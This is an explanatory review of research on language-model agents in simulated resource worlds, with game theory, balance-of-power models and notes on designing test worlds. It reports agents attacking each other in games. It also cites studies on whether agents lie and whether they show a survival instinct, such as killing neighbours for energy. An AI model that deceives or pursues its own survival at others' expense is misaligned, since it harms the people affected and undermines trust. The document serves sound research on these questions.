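# Cooperation, conflict and balance of power among language-model agents competing for simulated resources

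## What is being tested, and the ideas needed to follow it

Since about 2023, researchers have placed groups of language models in simulated worlds to study how they treat one another. Each model acts as an agent, which means it runs in a loop where it receives a description of the world, picks an action, and receives a description of the result. A typical world has a handful of agents and a scarce resource, such as food, fish, territory or money. Each agent can take more than its share, and in many worlds it can also attack a neighbour and take its resources. Some tasks yield more when several agents do them together. The agents' interests therefore partly agree and partly conflict, which makes this a mixed-motive setting.

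The question is what such a group settles into. The agents may share, form alliances, or fight until one of them owns everything. They may also reach a balance of power, in which no agent can take over because the others would combine against it. The outcome could come from the model, the wording of the prompt or the rules of the simulated world, and most of the work is in telling these causes apart.

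### How an agent plays a round

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a very simple game in which two agents choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. At the start of a round, each model receives a short text with the rules, a ranking of the four possible outcomes from best to worst, the round number and its name, Agent A or Agent B. It must return three fields: an action, its reasoning and a message, which the other agent sees only in some versions of the game. The program applies both actions at the same moment. If either agent attacks, the game ends; otherwise, the next round begins.

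The model retains nothing between rounds, so from the second round on, the program adds the agent's own earlier actions, messages and reasons to its prompt. An agent never sees the other's reasoning. In the basic version it does not see the other's moves either, though it can infer them because an attack would have ended the game. The prompt lists the action field before the reasoning field, so a model that fills them in that order commits to an action before it writes down why. This matters when interpreting the logs. Chupilkin also warns against treating them as a record of hidden mental states, whatever the order of the fields.

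The agents' goal is also written into the prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to act as a nation and maximise its "economic prosperity and geopolitical influence, measured in points". The prompt adds that points are the only measure of performance and that the other nation's efforts may come at the model's expense. Each side may send one short, non-binding sentence before it moves, and neither is told in advance when the game will end. If the agents then compete for influence, they have been instructed to seek it. More generally, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that this kind of behaviour comes from the model together with the memory, planning and action modules around it, and from the setting.

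Earlier work on the same questions used reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no knowledge and learn from reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two such agents on a grid to gather apples. Each could fire a beam, and two hits temporarily removed a rival. Nobody described the game to the agents. Each trained a small neural network by trial and error over 40 million steps. Hitting a rival earned no reward in itself, but the agents learned to do it often where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for long, and less where apples were plentiful. Their aggression can fairly be attributed to the incentives of that world, because they had nothing else to learn from.

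A language-model agent starts a run with its strategy largely set by its general training and its prompt. Its network usually does not change during the run, and it does not improve over millions of attempts, but its behaviour can still change between rounds because the text it reads changes. It may also recognise the game. One agent in Chupilkin's experiment wrote in its log "I will use backward induction", a textbook game-theory method explained below.

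### Three small games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation not to cooperate. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players can work this out, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher,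 who studied the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

The security dilemma is about fear between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the term for the way much of what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. One of the two games it uses to analyse this problem is the stag hunt, in which every player likes mutual restraint best.

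| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, because attacking yields 3 and staying peaceful yields 4. But if you expect an attack, you do better to attack as well. The game therefore has two equilibria, one peaceful and one hostile, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, holding back is better on average if you think the other side is more likely than not to hold back too. If the payoff for holding back while the other side attacks were −4 instead of 0, you would need to be more than five-sixths sure that the other side would hold back. This illustrates Jervis's argument that the harm from being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else.

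Experimenters do not always distinguish between the two games. Chupilkin calls his game a security dilemma, but his ranking of outcomes puts an unprovoked attack at the top, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis also worked with both games, but the label affects how readers interpret a result. An agent that attacks in the stag hunt can only be guarding against attack. In the prisoner's dilemma it has two motives, which Leibo and colleagues call greed and fear, and the action alone does not distinguish them.

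The third game is the commons problem, in which overuse can destroy a shared resource. Suppose a pasture survives only if enough herders limit their grazing. A herder who does so loses 2, and if the pasture survives, every herder gains 5, including those who did not limit their grazing. The table shows your own payoff.

| | Enough others hold back | Exactly one more is needed | Too few others hold back |
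|---|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| **You take freely** | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Taking freely is better in every case except the middle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes a game of this form and finds two kinds of equilibrium, in which either everyone takes and the resource fails, or exactly enough people hold back to preserve it. The second is hard to reach because a herder can rarely tell that the outcome depends on him, and the damage often shows only after he has chosen. Simulated commons such as GovSim, covered in a later section, add a stock that regrows between rounds.

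### Repeated play and the last round

When the prisoner's dilemma is played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Repetition can sustain cooperation because players can punish defection. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, and that both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. A player who always cooperates earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects now earns 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one third or more, so lasting cooperation is then an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any *p*, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who always defects.

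Many other equilibria lie between these two. Economists call the results that describe them folk theorems. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes the set of equilibrium outcomes as typically "essentially unrestricted" when players care enough about future payoffs. The main restriction is that each player must get at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in any given share of rounds, from none to all.

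Calling a simulation's outcome an equilibrium is therefore a weak explanation of it. If agents keep the peace for fifty rounds, the theory is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with fifty rounds of hostility. Something else determined the outcome, perhaps the model's tendencies, the prompt or the first move. A settled pattern, meaning behaviour that has stopped changing, may not even be an equilibrium, because the agents may never have tried a move that would have left one of them better off.

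In theory, a known last round prevents cooperation. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in round ten because nothing follows it. Both can foresee this in round nine, so cooperating then cannot secure cooperation later, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, depends on the strong assumption that each player is certain the other is rational, and stays certain even after a run of cooperative moves that a rational player would never have made. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

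Chupilkin's agents came much closer to the textbook prediction. His program ended every game by the tenth round, regardless of the prompt. When the prompt described the number of rounds as unknown, 52 of 80 two-agent games ended in an attack. When it gave the number as exactly ten, all 80 games did, 60 of them in the first round. Because an attack ends the game, the closest comparison with human play is probably the centipede game, in which players take turns and either one can end the game by taking a larger share. By backward induction, the first player should do so immediately, but real players rarely do.

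Chupilkin's prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify whether the rewards of peaceful rounds add up over the game. The case for patience above holds only if they do. An agent that applies the ranking to the game as a whole has much less reason to wait, so some of the early attacks may reflect how a model interpreted the ranking.

The unravelling also depends on which game is repeated. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game with a known end can sustain almost any outcome that the open-ended version can. The key condition, which the stag hunt meets, is that a single round has more than one equilibrium payoff. Players can plan to hold back in the final round if all has gone well and to attack if it has not, and the threat is believable because both endings are equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium,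 so its players have no believable threat for the final round. In games with three or more players, weaker players can also threaten to join against the strongest, which the next section covers.

### From programmed societies to language models

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in the 1990s, agents with a few fixed rules roamed a grid in search of sugar, and the researchers studied the resulting patterns of wealth, trade and combat. In the early 1980s, Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second, larger tournament, but finished fourteenth of fifty in a later rerun on much the same terms, which illustrates that a strategy's success depends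 on who else is playing. Leibo and colleagues let agents learn instead of giving them fixed rules. Alongside the apple game they built a hunting game, Wolfpack, and found that both could yield prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive over apples, where aiming at a rival is the harder skill, but more cooperative in the hunt, where coordinating with a partner is harder. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) takes as its starting point that agents trained on individual reward drift into selfish, mutually harmful play. More recently, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers faster versions of such worlds. Melting Pot, an older test suite, pairs trained agents with partners they have not met.

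Language models entered this research in 2023 with a virtual village whose inhabitants, as Zhang and colleagues recount, developed routines, held conversations and organised a Valentine's Day party. Simulations of competition soon followed. In one sandbox simulation that Zhang and colleagues describe, agents began with zero-sum rivalry and moved through interaction towards a social contract. Agents could now bargain, make promises and give reasons without anyone programming those abilities for the purpose. In the simplest of the new games, an attack takes no skill, because the model only has to write one word. This removes the difficulty of fighting, which shaped much of what Leibo and colleagues found.

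### Two aims, two kinds of proof

Some researchers want to know how deployed agents will behave when many of them, working for different owners, interact in the same market or network. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the ways these interactions can fail. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that such populations deserve study in their own right, partly so that platforms can prevent harms before deployment. They also propose criteria for what counts as an agent society, which the section on building test worlds covers. Other researchers want to use agents as proxies to study human conflict. Chupilkin supports this on practical grounds, because in real wars the number of actors, their beliefs and their history all vary at once, and experiments with people are costly and seldom record the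 reasoning that comes before a choice.

Forecasting how deployed agents will behave and learning about people require different evidence. Forecasts need results from models, instructions and powers like those in actual use, and those results must hold when the wording or model version changes. The models do not have to resemble people for this purpose. Learning about people requires human results from the same game, and the models' rush to attack under a known deadline counts against using them as stand-ins for people.

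A further problem with the proxy studies is that the models were very likely trained on texts describing the theory under test. When an agent gives a backward-induction argument and then attacks, the theory may have captured something about strategic behaviour, or the model may be repeating its training data. Chupilkin does not claim direct evidence about real states and presents the method as a way to probe mechanisms and generate hypotheses. Even for that purpose, it would help to know how much of the agreement with the theory is recall. The source of the argument matters less for forecasting what deployed agents will do, since the agent attacks either way.

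## When theory says no single actor can take over

In a two-player game, only the victim can stop an attacker. A third player can defend the victim, help the attacker, or wait and fight whoever is left. Political scientists and economists have modelled this situation for decades, mostly to understand states and ruling groups. In their models, nobody enforces promises. An actor's resources are also its strength, and it keeps them only if the others cannot or will not take them.

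An actor is dominant when it holds more than half of the total strength, because it can then defeat all the others combined. The models cover cases where no actor starts with that much. Their results differ, mostly because of small differences in their rules, such as who may stay out of a fight and how the winners divide the loot. Anyone who programs a simulated world has to choose these rules too.

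### Surviving and keeping what you have

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) distinguished two kinds of stability. A group has system stability if no member's existence is under threat, and resource stability if no member's holdings are under threat. Resource stability implies system stability, since an actor whose holdings never shrink cannot disappear, but a group can have system stability without resource stability.

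Suppose three actors hold 40, 35 and 25 units, and the side with more units always wins. No single actor is dominant, but any two can rob the third, so nobody's holdings are safe. If the two larger actors threaten the smallest, it can prevent the attack by giving 10 units to the strongest. The strongest has little reason to refuse, because a joint attack would not safely bring it more. Its partner would not want to let it hold more than 50.

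The holdings are now 50, 35 and 15. The largest actor has as much as the other two combined, so neither side can defeat the other. The largest could still team up with the middle actor against the smallest, but any loot it took would put it above half and let it take everything, so the middle actor should refuse. All three have survived, although two of the holdings changed.

Resource stability requires one actor to hold exactly half of all resources, as Polborn and Polborn (2025) note in *Power Consolidation* when they compare their model with earlier ones. If every actor holds less than half, the others can always combine to rob any one of them. If one holds more than half, it can rob the rest. In a simulated world where holdings shift a little every round through harvests or trade, agents would almost never meet this condition. System stability is more useful there, and easier to measure,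 by counting survivors.

The argument relies on what Niou and Ordeshook call their critical assumption, that before leaders fight or ally, they work out what later games their choice would lead to. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), they modelled the conflict move by move, with no outside mechanism to enforce agreements, and concluded that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world. The working paper behind that article, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), compares this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, which seems a fair description of how much the result proves. In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose had already added some of the missing complications, including growing resources, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

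### Robbery without cost

The economist James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) describes a world in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one, at no cost and with certainty. In the version closest to the example above, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth. A robbery can turn one division of wealth into another if the actors who would gain hold more wealth beforehand than those who would lose. Anyone whose holdings stay the same takes no part.

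Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, shows that the only divisions that withstand every possible robbery are those in which one actor owns everything or two actors own half each. Because so few divisions qualify, Jordan worked with a larger collection called a stable set, which he describes as an endogenous balance of power. No robbery leads from one division in the set to another, and every division outside the set can be turned into one inside it by a robbery. A stable set is not a Nash equilibrium, because it consists of divisions of wealth and does not specify who moves when.

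Jordan proved that when wealth is power there is exactly one stable set. It contains every division in which each actor's share is zero, one, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For three actors, the set is (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), in any order. Only (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) lets all three keep something. Equal thirds are not in the set because any two actors can take everything from the other and end up with half each.

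Holdings of 50, 35 and 15 are also unstable in Jordan's model, although they were frozen in Niou and Ordeshook's, where every actor must take a side in every conflict. Jordan's model lets actors stay out, so the middle actor can take everything the smallest has while the owner of half stands by, neither gaining nor losing. The two smaller actors are therefore safe from each other only if their holdings are equal.

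At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the owner of half and one of the others together hold three-quarters, enough to rob the third. As before, the robbery doesn't happen because the junior partner foresees being robbed next. Jordan proved that every stable set can be described this way, as the divisions that survive when actors share an expectation of where each robbery leads.

Equal shares among four actors are in the stable set, again because the actors look ahead. If each holds 25 units, two of them could overpower a third, 50 units to 25, and would then be rich enough to rob the fourth. If the fourth foresees this, it helps defend the third, which makes the sides equal at 50 each, and the attack fails. Under the same rules, equal shares among three actors can be unstable.

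The results depend on the formula for a coalition's strength. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, worked out or collected the three-actor results for several formulas. In one of them, the coalition with more members is stronger, and wealth only breaks ties. Jordan and Obadia analysed this case in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*.

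| A coalition's strength is | Divisions in the stable set, in any order |
|---|---|
| The sum of its members' wealth | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| The sum of the square roots of their wealth | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Its number of members, with wealth breaking ties | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| The wealth of its richest member | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

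Equal thirds are stable only in the bottom row, where two attackers together fight no better than the richer of them would alone, so ganging up brings no advantage. When an actor's strength is the square root of its wealth, each further unit of wealth adds less strength, so two poor actors can hold off one with twice their combined wealth. Where headcount comes first, one actor ends up with nothing. For some formulas, no stable set exists.

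Distance can also affect which divisions of wealth are stable. Jung placed the actors in regions and let them combine their power only when they were in the same one. With three actors, there is then a stable set that includes some divisions in which one actor owns more than half, because that actor cannot rob two victims in different places at once. Jung considers these divisions implausible as predictions, since the rich actor would eventually reach both victims. With four actors and two regions, there is no stable set. When Jung assumed that actors forecast the whole sequence of robberies, geography no longer changed which divisions were stable. Short-sighted and far-sighted agents on the same map could therefore settle on different divisions of wealth.

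### The weaker partner's refusal

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model in 2008 in which a defeated actor drops out for good and the survivors share its benefits in proportion to their power. Polborn and Polborn build on this model and set out its main argument. In the 2008 model, as in Jordan's, the stronger side always wins. But holdings of 40, 35 and 25 are stable in the 2008 model, while Jordan's actors would quickly overturn them.

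If three actors have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, any two could remove the third, but the stronger partner would then defeat the weaker one. The middle actor therefore refuses to join the strongest against the weakest, because it would then lose to its partner, 40 to 35. The weakest refuses to join the strongest for the same reason. The weakest and the middle actor could remove the strongest, 60 to 40, but the weakest refuses because it would then lose to the middle actor, 35 to 25. No alliance forms, so all three stay in place.

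The models disagree about this case because they have different rules for dividing loot, and those rules determine whether an alliance is safe to join. Jordan's robbers can choose any split, so the strongest and the middle actor can stop at 50 each, and neither can then attack the other. In the 2008 model the two cannot make themselves equal, so the stronger partner remains a threat. Polborn and Polborn also mention a 2019 extension by Fan in which actors may destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible.

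By the same logic, equality between the two weaker actors is dangerous for the strongest. If three actors hold 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the resources, the two weaker ones can join to remove the strongest, and neither then has an advantage over the other. They attack because each expects to get half of everything, compared with the 30 per cent it would keep in peace.

The same reasoning applies to four actors, but it takes more steps. Polborn and Polborn give the case of powers 20, 11, 7 and 3. Any alliance with the 20 endangers its other members, because once any other actor is gone, the 20 outweighs all those who remain combined. The three smaller actors could defeat the 20 together, 21 to 20, but the 11 would then outweigh the 7 and the 3 combined, so those two refuse and the arrangement is stable.

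If the weakest actor rises from 3 to 5, the three smaller actors can still defeat the largest, 23 to 20, but the 11 no longer outweighs the 7 and the 5 combined. The three survivors would be stable, so all three have a reason to attack, and the largest actor loses everything because the smallest became stronger. The largest actor's lead over the second is unchanged, so the change could not be detected from that lead alone.

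### When the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn make fights uncertain. A side with total strength *a* beats a side with total strength *d* with probability

*a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α).

In this contest rule, α sets how reliably the stronger side wins. If one side has 60 units and the other has 40, the stronger side wins 60 per cent of the time with α = 1, 69 per cent with α = 2 and 96 per cent with α = 8. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches the 2008 model, in which the stronger side always wins.

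In peace, the actors divide a prize worth 1 in proportion to their power. If fighting leaves two actors, they fight again unless α is 1. When α is 2, an actor with 60 per cent of the power gets 0.60 in peace but has a 0.69 chance of winning everything, so it attacks. When α is below 1, the weaker actor attacks because its chance of winning exceeds its share. An actor that joins an alliance therefore has to win twice, first alongside its partner and then against it.

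In this example, three actors have powers of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, and α = 2. The table shows what happens to the weaker member of each possible alliance, because the stronger member always gains from the attack.

| Attackers | Target | Chance that the attackers win | Weaker attacker's chance against its partner | What it expects overall | What it gets in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
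| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The two stronger actors attack the weakest. The middle actor knows that its partner will probably beat it afterwards, but it accepts a 43 per cent chance of winning because the first fight carries so little risk. If the outcomes of fights were certain, it would have refused. Polborn and Polborn compare this behaviour with the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and finally expelled those last three allies as well.

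A higher α makes such agreements rarer, because the weaker partner is less likely to win the last fight. But it also creates the danger that one actor will start a fight without anyone else's agreement. With the same powers and α = 8, the middle actor attacks the strongest. The weakest would have preferred peace but can no longer have it. If it stays out, it will probably face the strongest later, and its chance of ending up with everything is about 0.03, compared with about 0.06 if it joins the middle actor. So it joins, and the middle actor, which had 0.35 in peace, now has a 0.90 chance of taking the whole prize.

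For these three strengths, some attack benefits whoever launches it at every α above 1. The agreed attack on the weakest does so up to an α of about 4.5, and the lone attack on the strongest does so from about 3.5 upward. Peace in the 2008 model therefore depends partly on the rule that attackers must agree in advance.

Peaceful trios are possible but uncommon in Polborn and Polborn's model. They require clear differences in power between all three actors and fights that are neither too random nor too predictable. For example, with powers of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49 and α = 1.2, no actor gains from starting a fight, alone or with a partner. An equal split of power is not peaceful at any α above 1. With α = 2, two of the equal actors together beat the third with probability 0.80 and then have even chances against each other, so attacking raises each one's expected share from 0.33 to 0.40.

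When two actors fight, the third either stays out or joins the weaker one, because joining the stronger would mean risking elimination now and facing the more dangerous opponent later. A very weak third actor stays out, hoping it will have to win only one fight.

Polborn and Polborn assume that war destroys nothing, that actors do not mind risk, and that nobody can pay to be left alone. Each assumption makes war more attractive than it often is, but relaxing them does not always bring peace. If fighting destroys resources, two allies who have eliminated a third actor may prefer not to fight each other, which makes it safer to join the alliance.

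Payment does not necessarily solve the problem either. In standard two-player bargaining theory, some agreement is always better than war for both sides, but Gallop (2016) finds that this result holds only because the analysis is limited to two players. For example, suppose three actors are equally strong, whatever they are paid, and α = 2. Each pair can win the whole prize with probability 0.80, so its members need a combined share of at least 0.80 to stay content. The three pairs therefore need 2.40 in total. Each actor belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' combined shares add up to only 2.00, and no division satisfies them all. Equal shares would satisfy every pair if fighting destroyed at least a sixth of the prize.

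### Tests with human players

In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Douglas Van Belle (1998) tested game-theoretic claims by Niou, Ordeshook and others about which distributions of power let all participants survive. The test was a simulation of international politics for seven human players, run over the internet, which let him collect far more games than a laboratory could easily host. He deliberately made the simulated world messier than the models. He turned four propositions into five hypotheses and compared the distributions of power that arose during play with the number of players left at the end.

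The relationships gave some clear statistical results when Van Belle tested them one at a time. When he analyzed several factors together, he got an unexpected result, which he took as a reason for further work on the theory. He measured outcomes by counting survivors, which tests system stability but gives little evidence about whether holdings stop changing.

A second study from the same simulation is in some ways harder to reconcile with the theory. *Regime change and system stability* (Van Belle, 2000) found that changes of domestic political regime raised the threats to actors' survival, even though the simulation was designed to isolate the effects of the system as a whole. The formal models represent an actor only by its power, so a change inside it should not matter. For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent would be a change of instructions or of the underlying model partway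 through a run.

Both studies predate the models of Jordan, Acemoglu and colleagues, and Polborn and Polborn, so neither can show which model is right. Polborn and Polborn cite the historical observation that stable power-sharing among equals appears very rare, which fits their result. But in historical cases the contest rule is unknown and not held fixed. Rowat and Kerber note that their results assume actors who differ only in what they own, which limits the data that can be used to test those results. Real states and people rarely meet this assumption. Copies of one language model given identical prompts come much closer, but a mixed population of models does not.

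### Predictions a simulation can check

A useful test changes one rule of the simulated world and keeps the language model and prompt the same. If the agents' behaviour changes as the theory predicts, the new rule probably caused the change. If their behaviour stays the same, the language model's habits or the prompt's wording more likely explain it. The theoretical models above suggest several such tests.

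- Start three agents with equal shares in a world where allies' strengths add up. Two should turn on the third. Then let a coalition fight only as well as its richest member, and equal shares should last. Lasting equality under both rules would suggest that the agents have a taste for fairness, or instructions that favour it.
- Start four agents with equal shares, let them rob without cost, and make strength the sum of wealth. Equality should hold if bystanders see that they would be next.
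- Offer a weaker agent an alliance with a stronger one against a third. When strength reliably decides fights and loot follows power, it should refuse. When the partners can split the loot so that they finish equal, it should accept.
- Give four agents powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, with certain victory for the stronger side, and then repeat the run with 5 in place of 3. The largest should be safe in the original run and come under attack in the other.
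- Raise α for agents with powers of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. Agreed attacks on the weakest should give way to lone attacks on the strongest, with the weakest joining in.
- Record what third parties do once a fight starts. Under Polborn and Polborn's rules, help for the stronger side counts against the theory at any α above 1.

The tests need at least three agents, and the outcome depends heavily on whether an attack can target a single victim. Chupilkin compared two-agent and three-agent versions of his attack game, which a later section covers. Conquest board games give agents many more chances to join forces against a leader.

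Repetition complicates all of these predictions. Polborn and Polborn assume that an actor who passes up an attack can count on peace afterwards. An agent in a long simulation has no such assurance, and may strike early for fear of being attacked. Peace is therefore harder to keep than in their model, and they prove that their approach gives an upper limit on the cases in which a trio is stable under any particular order of moves. But repeated play can also sustain arrangements that these models rule out, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

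The theory predicts that an agent will refuse to join a stronger partner when the contest rules make the outcome nearly certain. An agent that joins anyway, and then loses everything to that partner, may have ignored the next fight or expected the partner to keep a promise. Private reasoning written before the choice can help separate these explanations, and so can a rerun in which the prompt spells out what the partner could do afterwards. An agent that refuses in the rerun probably failed to look ahead the first time, while one that still joins more likely trusted its partner.

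## How a test world is built

To test the theory, a researcher has to turn it into a program and a prompt. Every assumption becomes a rule, such as how much an attacker wins or who can see whose holdings, and every rule changes what an agent gains by working, sharing or fighting. The researcher can calculate many of these gains before running any language model, and use them to predict what an agent would do if it simply followed the incentives. The models' behaviour is informative mainly where it differs from this prediction.

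### A world with four agents

Suppose four agents hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 units. In each round, an agent chooses one of three actions.

- It can work and earn 2 units.
- It can join a project with one partner. Each partner pays 3 units and the project returns 10, which they split equally, so each nets 2. An agent whose partner stays away loses its 3 units.
- It can attack another agent, alone or with allies. The winning side takes half of what the losing side holds, and allies split the loot equally.

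Holdings also serve as military strength. The chance of winning follows the contest rule from the previous section with α = 2, and allies add their strengths together.

An agent with 30 units that attacks one with 20 wins with probability 900/1,300, or 0.692. It gains 10 units if it wins and loses 15 if it doesn't, so its expected gain is 0.692 × 10 − 0.308 × 15 = 2.3 units, slightly more than it would earn by working. If an attack also uses up 1 unit from each attacker, the expected gain falls to 1.3 and working is the better choice.

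The two 20s could balance by attacking a 30 together. They would win with probability 0.64, and each would gain 7.5 or lose 10, for an expected gain of 1.2. Each would gain 2 by working instead, but fear of attack can make striking first the better choice. Suppose each 20 believes that a 30 will attack it with probability *q* unless the two 20s strike first. The target of a lone attack loses 2.3 on average, so the expected gain from working falls to 2 − 2.3*q*, and striking first is better once *q* exceeds about 0.35.

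Attacks on weak agents have the highest expected gains. If the two agents holding 30 jointly attack one holding 20, they win with probability 0.9 and each has an expected gain of 3.0. If an agent holding 20 joins one holding 30 against the other agent holding 20, its expected gain is 2.9, more than twice what it would get from balancing. Its partner's expected gain is only 2.2, slightly less than from attacking alone, so the partner has reason to demand more than half of the loot. Winning also makes the next attack more attractive. An agent holding 30 that beats one holding 20 then holds 40, and its expected gain from attacking the remaining agent holding 20 is 4.0.

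Because the rules of this world reward ganging up on the poorest agent, language models' doing so would not be evidence of an aggressive disposition.

### Changing one number

The table shows what each attacker expects to gain as α changes. Everything else stays the same, and work still earns 2.

| α | A 20 attacks a 30 | A 30 attacks a 20 | Both 30s attack a 20 | Both 20s attack a 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
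| 0 | +2.50 | −2.50 | −5.00 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.31 | +2.31 | +3.00 | +1.20 |
| 3 | −4.29 | +4.29 | +4.29 | +2.31 |

With α = 0, every fight is a coin toss, and a poor agent gains by attacking a rich one because it risks 10 units to win 15. With α = 1, the stronger side's better chance of winning exactly offsets its larger stake, so nobody should fight. With α = 2, the rich should attack the poor. With α = 3, they have even more reason to, but the two agents with 20 units also do better by attacking an agent with 30 than by working. A researcher might therefore conclude that language models are peaceful after running only the world with α = 1, or aggressive after running only the one with α = 3.

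De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, but their agents are not language models. They call a contest "rich-rewarding" when the exponent is 1 or more and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. In their model, as in the four-agent world, fights only transfer wealth, so a population that stops producing has less and less to fight over.

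The return from work and the losses from war matter as much. If work earns 1 instead of 2, balancing yields more than work even at α = 2. If work earns 4, no attack can give all its members as much as working would. If each attacker loses 1 in war, the two 30s get exactly 2 each from their joint attack, the same as from work.

The joint project is flawed because an agent can never gain by choosing it over work. It pays the same as work when both partners turn up, and an agent that turns up alone loses 3 units. If the agents avoid the project, the designer learns nothing about their willingness to cooperate. Raising the return from 10 to 14 turns the project into a stag hunt. Each partner nets 4 when both turn up, so joining is better than working for an agent that is at least 71 per cent sure its partner will turn up.

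Published worlds allow similar checks. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put sixteen agents on a grid with eight food sites that each regrow 3 units a turn. The main experiment varied only upkeep, the food each agent must consume every turn. At the lowest upkeep in that experiment, 2 units, the agents need 32 units a turn, but the sites regrow only 24. At the highest, 7 units, regrowth can feed only three agents. So at every upkeep level in the experiment, some agents must die once the reserves run out, however they behave.

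### Resources, force and survival

The value of restraint depends on how a resource regrows. In Pasichnyk's arena, each site regrows a fixed amount whatever the agents took before, so they compete for food but cannot ruin the supply. Restraint matters more when overuse reduces future growth, and differently when nothing regrows. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, built a world where nothing regrows, and twenty agents draw on a shared biosphere and all lose if it runs out. The prompt leads the agents to believe they can restore it, but the program blocks every attempt. Their choices therefore have to be judged by what they believed, although the outcome depends on the real rule.

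Designers also choose whether holdings give military strength. If they do, each victory makes the next one easier. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of the board game Risk, in which troops both hold territory and fight, and controlling a whole region brings extra troops every turn. Pasichnyk gives each agent a strength score that is separate from its food, so a starving agent can still be dangerous. Bhandary and colleagues separate weapons from industry, which forces agents to choose between arming and producing.

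Test worlds also differ in what an attacker gains and loses. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let an agent kill a neighbour and take its energy, and they mention no penalty or risk of failure in the prompt. In Bhandary and colleagues' world, the side with more weapons always wins, but it loses as many weapons as its victim had. Even a stronger attacker therefore loses many weapons against a well-armed neighbour, but it loses none against an unarmed one. O'Neill and colleagues give extra troops to whoever eliminates a player, which rewards finishing off weak players.

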